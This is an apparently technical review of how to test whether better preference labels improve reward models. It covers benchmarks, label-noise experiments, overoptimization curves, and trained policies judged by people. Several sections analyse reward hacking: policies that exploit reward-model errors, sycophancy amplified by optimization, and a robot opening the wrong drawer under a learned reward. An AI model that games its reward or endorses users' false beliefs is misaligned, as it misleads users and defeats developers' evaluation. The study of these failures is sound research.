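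Some evidence suggests that Skywork's pipeline as a whole did more than copy AI preferences. The PPE Correctness benchmark tests whether reward models score unambiguously correct responses higher. Skywork's finished reward model scored 83.4, compared with 62.5 for an earlier Skywork model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. But the finished model also trained on 26 million curated pairs, so the gain doesn't establish what the search and AI tools contributed. Separate PPE Correctness scores for the three labeling conditions would measure that contribution much better.

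*DeepResearch RewardBench* defends its AI-made labels against the charge of circularity partly by noting that neither of its main judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, is among the 19 models it tests. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception because it scored some reports early in the labeling.

The results give limited support to the worry that the labels favor the judges and related models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller model related to one judge, has the highest average score, 78.9%. GPT-4.1 does best on pairs, 4.4 points ahead of the next model. But GPT-4.1 drops to 60.1% when choosing the best of three reports, behind several models that played no part in the labeling. Two Qwen models also come within about a point of Gemini-2.5-Flash's average. A shared preference for long reports is unlikely to explain much of the high scores, because the benchmark compares only reports of similar length.

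A judge can also disagree with a benchmark label without making an error. In one benchmark task, the reports had to compare two ways of improving small language models, reinforcement learning and distillation, which trains them to imitate a larger model. Three AI judges preferred a report with recent citations and concrete results. The label favored the other report because the scoring rubric gave a third of its weight to explaining why distillation works better, so the judges were counted as wrong for applying a different standard.

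In another case, two AI judges misread the unit *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion and wrongly dismissed a Chinese film's box-office total as a fabrication. Someone can resolve that disagreement by checking box-office records, unlike a disagreement over how much weight an explanation of distillation deserves.

Some evaluation labels depend partly on the output of AI models. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) offers a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, as a benchmark for reward models. The cleaning included having GPT-4 relabel entries four times to find ambiguous pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reverses the human labels that conflict with its model's, which affects 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarization dataset, and treats the resulting labels as ground truth in all its experiments.

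Many of the labels may well have been wrong before they were reversed, and *RLTHF* reports that the new labels trained better policies than the old ones. But where the raters were right and the model was wrong, the test now treats the model's error as the correct answer. If the developer's raters use a similar model as an aid, they will have an unfair advantage on that test.

A benchmark's protocol needs examining even when human experts supply the labels. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for reward models that judge edited images, and had experts discuss the images in pairs before ranking them. To justify this, they compared four experts working alone with four pairs on the same samples. On whether an edit had preserved the rest of the image, exact agreement was 82.88% among the single experts and 95.00% among the pairs.

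Luo and colleagues didn't train reward models on the two sets of labels, so their comparison can't show whether discussion produces better training data. It also doesn't establish that discussion makes labels more accurate. Discussion may help experts notice small defects, as Luo and colleagues argue, but a confident expert can also talk a partner into a mistake. They compared each ranking with a majority vote, but they built the vote from the same rankings. Checking both sets of labels against image defects planted in advance would have been more informative.

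### Label format and the training loss

Even if the benchmark's labels are sound, a reward model may score higher because of how the developer trained it. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether separate ratings or direct preferences make better training labels. They couldn't use existing datasets to compare the two because the datasets with ratings and those with preferences contained different prompts and responses.

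Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues trained all the reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | What training used | RewardBench score |
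|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | The rating of each response | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Only which response was better | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Which was better, and by how much | 92.7 |

The model in the bottom row used a modified version of the Bradley-Terry loss. With m equal to 1, 2 or 3 for increasingly strong preferences, and y again the response the rater chose, it is

loss = −m log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

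so a pair with a strong preference counts three times as much as a pair with a slight one. Merely including the strength wasn't enough. Another version of the loss pushed for a larger score gap when the preference was stronger, and it scored 91.5, no better than ignoring the strength altogether.

Comparing ratings only with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would show a 1.5-point advantage for ratings, but changing the loss while keeping the same labels recovers 1.2 of those points. The remaining 0.3-point difference is too small to mean much on a benchmark of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little if training makes full use of what the annotators recorded, and their results support that for this dataset.

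These results don't completely separate the effect of label format from the effect of the loss, because models trained on ratings used one type of loss and models trained on preferences used another. Using the same loss for both would require converting one format into the other. Wang and colleagues tried converting ratings into preferences in early experiments, and the resulting models were comparatively poor. The conversion loses information, since annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating. Training first on the ratings and then on the preferences gave a score of 93.7, which suggests that each format contained information the other lacked.

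Two other parts of the protocol limit the comparison. Annotators rated the responses before comparing them, so the preferences may partly reflect the ratings, and labels from separate teams might have differed more. Wang and colleagues also removed 10% of tasks because the annotators' preferences were too far apart, and excluded a further 22% of samples because their average preference rounded to zero. These steps raised chance-corrected agreement on the preferences from 0.489 to 0.878. The preference models' scores therefore reflect the exclusion of difficult pairs as well as the use of preferences.

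The developer's fact-checking step could be misjudged in the same way. If the new form also asks raters how much better one response is, and the training loss uses their answers, the reward model may improve even if the search tool made no difference.

### How much a benchmark responds to better labels

To interpret a small difference in score, the developer needs to know how much the score would change if the labels were much better or much worse. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. They used four preference datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

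With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best held-out accuracy, and more than 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped and report the same pattern on RewardBench.

"Unaffected" is too strong, because guessing scores 50%. If the best accuracy is 70%, for instance, guessing would keep 71% of it. A model that keeps 95.4% scores 66.8%, a modest loss, but one that keeps 78.9% scores 55.2% and loses most of the advantage over guessing.

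Still, most of the models held up well, and the reason is simple. If raters prefer a response with probability p and a share ε of the labels is then flipped at random, the new probability p′ satisfies

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Flipping 30% of the labels reduces a preference's distance from an even split to 40% of its original size. A response that raters preferred 90% of the time is then preferred in 66% of the labels. Its lead in score falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but it still scores higher than the alternative. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their models' predicted probabilities likewise moved toward 50%.

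Randomly flipped labels weaken the signal, so a reward model needs more pairs to learn it. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about six when ε is 30%. The datasets in this experiment had about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 were often enough for RewardBench, and that adding more usually improved the score little and sometimes lowered it. These datasets could therefore tolerate a lot of random error, though a dataset of only 2,000 labels would tolerate less.

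If flipping 30% of the labels barely changes a benchmark score, cutting random errors from 20% to 10% is unlikely to change it detectably, even though that would be a large improvement in the labels. A flat score therefore isn't good evidence that the fact-checking step failed.

In an example with AI annotators, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same training data and trained a reward model on each set of labels. GPT-5 matched the experts' judgments of overall image quality 75.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 70.5% of the time. This five-point gap almost disappeared in the reward models, which scored 63.8% when trained on GPT-5's labels and 63.7% when trained on GPT-4.1's. With 1,238 test pairs, each reward model's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a real difference of a point or two could easily have gone undetected.

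The predicted probabilities may reveal random errors in the labels that accuracy doesn't. If a reward model trained on the new labels is more confident than one trained on the old labels for the same pairs, the new labels are probably more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Reward model A in the invented example, for instance, is very confident that longer responses are better.

Errors that follow a pattern reduce accuracy far more than random ones. Suppose the shorter response is correct in 30% of pairs and raters mislabel exactly those pairs. As in the flipping experiment, 30% of the labels are wrong, but a reward model that learns to choose the longer response will also be wrong on 30% of pairs. A developer can learn almost nothing from random flips about how this kind of error would affect benchmark results.

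*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) sets up a closer test. It uses a statistical model to estimate from each pair's features how likely the pair is to be mislabeled, then flips the labels with the highest probabilities, up to 40% of the data. The developer could adapt this to length by changing 5%, 10% and then 20% of the new labels to favor the longer response, and training several reward models at each level. If the benchmark score falls by more than it varies between repeated runs, the benchmark can detect that amount of length bias. If the score rises, the benchmark's own labels probably favor length too, and the developer should not use it to judge the fact-checking step.

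Some benchmarks are much better suited to testing a preference-labeling protocol than others. RM-Bench varies the style of correct and incorrect responses so that style sometimes favors the incorrect one. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the second version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, it scored 88.9% when style favored the correct response and 42.1% when style favored the incorrect one.

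## What overoptimization curves reveal about the labels

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses collected beforehand. During training, the policy moves toward the responses that score highest, including kinds that were rare in the labeled data, where the scores are least reliable. An overoptimization curve shows how true quality changes as the developer optimizes the policy harder against the reward model.

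### How to make a curve

For best-of-n, the developer samples a large pool of responses to each prompt from the initial policy. For each value of n, he works out which response the reward model would choose from n candidates, then records the average score and the average true quality of the chosen responses. The KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-n sampling, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives an upper limit on the KL divergence from the initial policy. The limit is about 1.8 when n is 16, 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10.0 when n is 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the researcher saves copies of the policy during training and uses each copy's responses to estimate its KL divergence.

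The developer then plots the reward model's score and the true quality against the square root of the KL divergence. The score usually keeps climbing in a roughly straight line, while true quality tends to climb at first and then level off or fall. The developer hopes better labels will move this turning point to a higher KL divergence.

### The original experiment

The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters at every point would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a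 policy against each.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the initial policy, they fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. A higher α means faster gains at first, and a higher β means optimization erodes them sooner. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

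Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial, which makes a good fit less impressive. But they chose the best-of-n form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and those scores declined more slowly under optimization. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training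 settings.

They also considered why true quality turns down. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would raise true quality by a fixed fraction of the rise in score:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

Noise of this kind reduces the gain but never reverses it. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses outside the range of the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" is no longer true.

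### What later studies changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and vary the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theoretical model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

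σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If K is much larger than log(pM), the developer is optimizing beyond what the labels can support.

In the experiments, peak gold score rose in line with √(log M). The evidence for that exact form is modest, because √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model and plain log M explained 99.0%. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

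*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the method to training without a separate reward model. It replaces the gold score with the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4, and the reinforcement-learning formula still fits well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### The gold model supplies the labels

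In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, every label agrees with the gold score, yet the curves still turn down. A downturn therefore doesn't prove that the labels are bad, since a reward model trained on error-free labels can still score unfamiliar responses incorrectly.

The same design makes it impossible to observe the effect of human labeling errors. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because labels can differ from what people actually want and their setup doesn't capture the resulting overoptimization. The noise in the newer experiment doesn't show this effect either, because it favors neither long responses nor confident ones.

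An invented example shows what a gold model can miss. Suppose that accuracy q and length l are independent standard normal variables across responses. Users value accuracy and mildly dislike length, so the true value of a response is q − 0.6l. The raters favor long responses, and the reward model learns q + 2l from their labels.

The learned reward has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the learned reward by 1.77 × 2.24 = 3.95 on average. Accuracy accounts for a fifth of the variance, so it rises by a fifth of 3.95, or 0.79. Length has a weight of 2 in the reward, so it rises twice as much, by 1.58.

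| Measure | Average change under best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, q + 2l | +3.95 |
| Accuracy, q | +0.79 |
| Length, l | +1.58 |
| True value, q − 0.6l | −0.16 |
| Gold model with the same length bias, q + 2l | +3.95 |

The responses become more accurate, but the extra length harms users more than the accuracy helps them. A developer who measures quality with the biased gold model sees only improvement, no matter how large n gets. A gold model with half the bias, q + l, would still show a gain of 2.37.

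The developer could have found this error without optimizing anything. On random pairs, the reward model prefers the truly better response only 47.6% of the time, so checking a few hundred pairs would show that it is about as accurate as guessing.

In this example, true value falls from the start because extra length always does the same harm. A turning point appears if the effect changes as length increases. Suppose users like some extra length and then tire of it, so that true value is q + 0.6l − 0.3l². The expected true value of a response with learned reward r is then 0.44r − 0.048r² − 0.06, which rises until r reaches about 4.6 and then falls.

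Researchers could make a synthetic study more informative about labeling by adding a bias to the gold model's labels, for instance by choosing the longer response in a fifth of pairs regardless of quality. They would still score the policy with the original gold model. The experiment would show how much damage that bias does, but the developer would need other evidence that real raters have it.

### Splitting the labels in half

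In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used real human labels. They divided Anthropic's preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and scored those policies with the second. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's average score was higher than the second's. Larger reward models were more robust to this overoptimization than smaller ones.

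Training two reward models on separate halves of the data can reveal overfitting to a particular sample of labels. The first model picks up accidental patterns in its half, and the policy trained against it exploits them. The second model learned from different comparisons, so it doesn't reward those patterns.

However, both halves of the data come from the same protocol, so a bias that the raters shared would raise both models' scores. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so they could have shared a preference for confident prose, for example.

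In the length example, suppose that each half of the labels trains a reward model whose score is q + 2l plus an independent, standard normal error. Choosing the best of 16 responses by the first model's score raises that score by 4.33 and the second model's by 3.60, while true value falls by 0.14. The gap of 0.72 comes entirely from the independent errors, because the length bias raises both scores equally. More labels would shrink these errors and close the gap, which would look like an improvement, but the loss of true value would grow slightly, to 0.16.

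Bai and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive, because the two reward models could fail in the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues add in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that both models started from the same pretraining data, which may have made the problem look smaller than it was.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size on the same labeled data, combining five random seeds for pretraining with five for the later training on labels. Within each group, the models had similar held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But on summarization and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time.

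The labels were identical and the accuracies nearly so, yet changing a random seed changed what the reward models selected. This is a serious problem for a developer who compares protocols by drawing one curve for each, because the difference between the curves may come from the seeds. The result also counts against a suggestion by Gao and colleagues, based on weak evidence, that reward models with equal loss on held-out labels resist optimization equally well.

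Eisenstein and colleagues also tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models and can penalize responses on which the models disagree. Ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds, but they didn't help with errors that all the members shared. For example, policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

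These shared errors could come from the labels or from something else the reward models had in common, so the experiment doesn't establish that the protocols caused them. It does show that agreement among reward models, like agreement among raters, is weak evidence that a response is good.

### From a small label bias to a large change in behavior

Optimization is most useful as a test when a bias affects a narrow class of responses and so barely changes average accuracy. Shapira and colleagues explain why in their analysis of sycophancy, which examines when optimization makes the policy more likely to agree with a false belief stated in the user's prompt.

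Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let t be the strength of optimization, the inverse of the weight on the KL penalty. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(tr), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The share of agreeing responses therefore changes by

Cov(g, e^(tr)) / E[e^(tr)],

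where both terms use the initial policy's responses to the prompt. Agreement grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing responses are over-represented among those with high rewards. For weak optimization, the change is approximately

t × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the initial share of agreeing responses. Best-of-n works similarly. The change is n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of the initial policy's responses that score no higher than the given one.

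Optimization can amplify a small bias in the labels. Suppose raters choose a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time. If the responses differ in no other way, the Bradley-Terry model gives agreement a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and optimization multiplies the odds that the policy agrees by 1.5^t. If a revised protocol lowers the raters' preference for agreement to 45%, the multiplier becomes (0.45/0.55)^t, and optimization reduces agreement.

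| Optimization strength t | Policy agrees, raters at 60% | Policy agrees, raters at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 17% |
| 5 | 65% | 8% |
| 10 | 94% | 3% |

If such comparisons make up 2% of the data, the revision changes the overall share of labels favoring one side by only 0.3 percentage points. Even against checked answers, the two reward models' accuracy would differ by at most two points. After strong optimization, their policies would differ by about 90 points in how often they endorse a false belief. (Real responses differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so the growth would usually be slower.)

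Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds across comparisons between agreeing and correcting responses, not only on how many comparisons each side wins. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer it 60% of the time over nine of them, but only 2% of the time over the tenth, an excellent correction. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 3.89)/10, or about −0.02. The agreeing response wins most comparisons, but the learned reward slightly favors correction on average.

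Strong optimization can also shift behavior in the opposite direction from weak optimization, because e^(tr) increasingly favors the highest rewards. Even if agreeing responses score worse on average, a few with exceptional scores may eventually dominate. A developer should therefore measure behavior at several optimization strengths.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory with public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then applied best-of-n with a separate policy. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had earned the higher average reward, and less common on the others.

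The experiment supports the link from reward to behavior better than the link from labels to reward. A reward model may score agreement highly because raters preferred it, or because the model can't distinguish true statements from false ones. The theory assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, so it doesn't address that question. To test the labels, a developer would train the same reward model separately on labels from two protocols and compare the resulting policies on prompts with known answers.

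Shapira and colleagues suggest one protocol change worth testing in this way. They conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. Having an independent rater label the responses would weaken that link.

### Errors that rising quality conceals

Even an accurate measure of overall quality can miss a bias, because the policy may improve in most respects while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in robotics. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards that the Robometer model computed from camera images. For comparison, they trained the same initial policy on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task.

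| Source of the reward | Change in task success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. An ordinary overoptimization curve that used task success to measure true quality would have shown only improvement under Robometer. Because both conditions used the same task, optimizer and starting policy, the difference in wrong-drawer failures must come from the reward.

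Robometer's overall accuracy had given no warning. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 53.9%. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall = λ × (success against wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × (success against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here λ is about 17%, and Robometer ranked successes above other failures about 91% of the time, so its easy comparisons hid the hard ones.

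Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Most attempts achieved little and scored low, so optimization replaced them with both of the higher-scoring outcomes. Wrong-drawer failures became more common because they scored above the overall average, even though they scored slightly below successes. Shapira and colleagues found the same condition for sycophancy, with two outcomes instead of three.

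The same thing could happen with language. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, 20% are confidently wrong and 50% are muddled, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5 respectively. With t equal to 1, correct answers rise to 52%, confidently wrong answers rise to 28% and muddled ones fall to 19%. The average answer is better, but the policy misleads users more often. The developer has to plot confident errors separately to see this.

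Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a check that the developer can run before training. The developer collects responses from the initial policy, sorts them by outcome, and compares the average reward for the suspected failure with the average for the responses it could replace. If the failure scores higher, optimization should make it more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements of cubes would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. That failure rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.

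A developer could run the check on reward models from both labeling protocols by sorting a few hundred responses. The developer must know which failure to look for, though, and failures are easier to define in robot tasks than in open-ended conversation. The check also tests the reward model as a whole. Luo and colleagues trace Robometer's mistake to its training data, which they say should include more examples of the right action performed on the wrong object. They didn't compare ways of labeling that data.

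### When a later turning point counts

If the turning point comes later with the fact-checking protocol than with the old one, this is evidence of better labels only if both protocols supply the same number of labels, because more data delays the decline even if each label is no better. Both protocols must also follow the same schedule for collecting labels and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh labels and retraining over k rounds would add βd log k to the final quality under reinforcement learning if α and β stayed constant, though they did not test this prediction.

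The reward models and policies being compared must match in size and starting point, and the developer should repeat the procedure with several seeds, including different pretraining seeds if the budget allows. The training method must match too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports less overoptimization when the reward model is updated during reinforcement learning with information from inside the policy. This method uses no additional labels, so an improvement of that kind is not evidence about the labeling protocol.

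Both curves should cover the same range of KL divergence and use the same optimization method. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a later peak under reinforcement learning may reflect only the change of method. If one experiment stops before its curve peaks, the developer can compare quality up to that point but can't tell which curve peaks later.

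The height of the curve matters as well. Take two invented best-of-n curves that follow the formula of Gao and colleagues:

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 9.0 |
| Gain in true quality at the peak | 1.25 | 0.90 |

The new protocol's curve turns down later, but the old protocol produces better responses at every KL divergence below 16. A developer free to stop at the best point would choose the old protocol. In the extreme case, the curve for a reward model trained on random labels may never turn down, because the model never improves the policy.

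Above all, the developer must measure true quality against an independent standard. For best-of-n, this takes fewer checks than the number of points on the curve suggests, because both reward models can choose from the same pool of responses and the developer needs to check each response only once. With 200 factual prompts and 64 responses to each, 12,800 checks would cover both curves at every n up to 64. The developer would need fewer if he checked only the responses that the reward models rank near the top.

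## Trained policies judged by people and by AI judges

Developers want better labels so that they can train a better policy, so comparing finished policies seems like the decisive test. The developer trains one policy on labels from the old protocol and another on labels from the fact-checking protocol, gives both the same prompts, and asks judges which response is better. Any change the labels cause in the reward model or during optimization can affect the result. The same judges also evaluate both policies, which avoids the mistake of comparing scores on different sets of labels.

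The evaluation becomes circular again if the judges answer the same question as the training raters under the same conditions. Judges who get the same instructions and the same few minutes, without a search tool, will tend to choose the confident answer about the bridge for the same reason the raters did. Held-out accuracy has this flaw too, but optimization makes it worse because the trained policy produces more of the responses that people misjudge under these conditions.

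### How judges' errors change a win rate

Suppose that the new policy's response is truly better on a share w of prompts. Let u be the probability that a judge wrongly picks the old policy's response on those prompts, and v the probability that a judge wrongly picks the new policy's response on the others. Then

measured win rate = w(1 − u) + (1 − w)v.

If the two probabilities are equal and below one half, the judges' errors shrink a lead without reversing it, just as random label errors do. Errors that favor one policy can reverse the lead. For example, a new policy that is better on only 45% of prompts wins 62.5% of comparisons if judges wrongly pick it on 40% of the prompts where it is worse and wrongly reject it on 10% of the prompts where it is better.

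In the developer's case, the judges' errors could favor either policy. Judges without a search tool will tend to favor the policy trained on labels from people who also lacked one, and judges with the tool will repeat any errors the tool introduces.

### The summarizer that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem in an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. They were instructed to look for a useful summary that accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and to mark down information that wasn't in the text.

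Ziegler and colleagues compared the summarizer trained with 60,000 labels against several alternatives on 1,024 texts from each dataset. Three labelers judged each comparison, using the same instructions as in training, and the majority vote determined the result.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained summarizer preferred to human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text preferred to human-written reference | 97% | 89% |
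| Trained summarizer preferred to first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

Labelers favored the first three sentences of the text, which took no training to produce, as strongly as they favored the trained summarizer in the top row. The summarizer had learned a similar approach, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, although it chose which sentences to copy and usually skipped greetings and other preamble.

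Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and the original model was accurate when it happened to copy, so training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. For a model trained to imitate the reference summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate. That model often swapped names or ran sentences together, so the labelers had good reason to prefer the one that copied.

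But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that some labelers used copying as a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the text is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. The researchers were collecting labels continuously while the policy trained, which made quality control harder, and they didn't catch the problem in time.

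Agreement rates weakly support the second explanation. On TL;DR, two labelers chose the same summary out of four 46% of the time and two researchers 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time. We would expect this pattern if the labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't. But the margins of error are wide, and on a separate task about positive writing, labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more than with one another.

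Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it. They wrote that such an evaluation shows that training has fitted the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about. They regularly checked the models by labeling outputs themselves, but were uneasy about reporting their own judgments and published only the accuracy counts.

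The labelers' enthusiasm may have been partly justified, because the references were weak. A year later, a second OpenAI team found that its more closely supervised labelers also preferred the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles to the references, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. On TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, however, copying did poorly with the new labelers. The labeling shortcut is therefore a better explanation for the Reddit result than for the news result, though the second team also used shorter summaries and removed many poor references.

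### Closer supervision of the raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the second team, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), set out to fix the labeling. They defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired labelers to apply that judgment on a larger scale. They switched from continuous labeling to large batches, which left time to inspect the work before retraining.

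During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep labelers who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. The rest could ask questions in a shared chat room and discuss disagreements in video calls. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

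On one set of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2), while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Agreement with the researchers is a more useful measure than agreement between labelers, because the researchers defined the target. The similar rates suggest that most of the remaining disagreement came from close calls rather than from different ideas of quality. But the labelers learned the task from the researchers, so they might also miss invented details that the researchers tended to miss.

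Labelers preferred the summaries of a trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human references 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate reference summaries, the figure was 43%. A trained 6.7-billion-parameter policy was preferred to the references about 70% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered that figure to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

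These results are more credible than the 96% from the earlier experiment, even though the labelers again came from the group that supplied the training labels. On the comparisons in the main evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. The short posts also helped, because labelers could check a summary against the whole post, which raters can't do for an answer about an unfamiliar bridge.

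Stiennon and colleagues also showed that judges from the training group can catch some failures. When the researchers optimized policies much harder against an earlier reward model, labelers began to dislike the summaries that the model scored highly. The reward model had made mistakes that its raters didn't share. Having people judge a finished policy is a good way to find such mistakes, but it can't reveal errors that the reward model learned from those same people.

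The two experiments are not a controlled test of the labeling protocols, because the second one used larger models, filtered the Reddit data, imposed a different length limit and changed the training algorithm. A much better way to isolate the effect of the labels would have been to train the same model on labels from each protocol, then have people outside both groups judge the summaries.

### Judges who answer the training question

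An evaluation may favor a labeling protocol if it asks judges the same question the protocol asked labelers, even if the judges had no part in the training labels. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained some reward models on ratings of single responses from 1 to 7 and others on choices between two responses. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 prompts. Some human judges chose between the two responses, while others rated each response alone, and the one with the higher rating won.

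| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate, human choices | Gain in win rate, human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Choices between responses | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |

The gains are relative to a single random response from Alpaca-7B, which won 33.9% of the time when judges chose between responses. A developer who evaluated the policies with choices would conclude that choices make much better training labels than ratings, while one who evaluated them with ratings would see no reason to prefer either kind of label.

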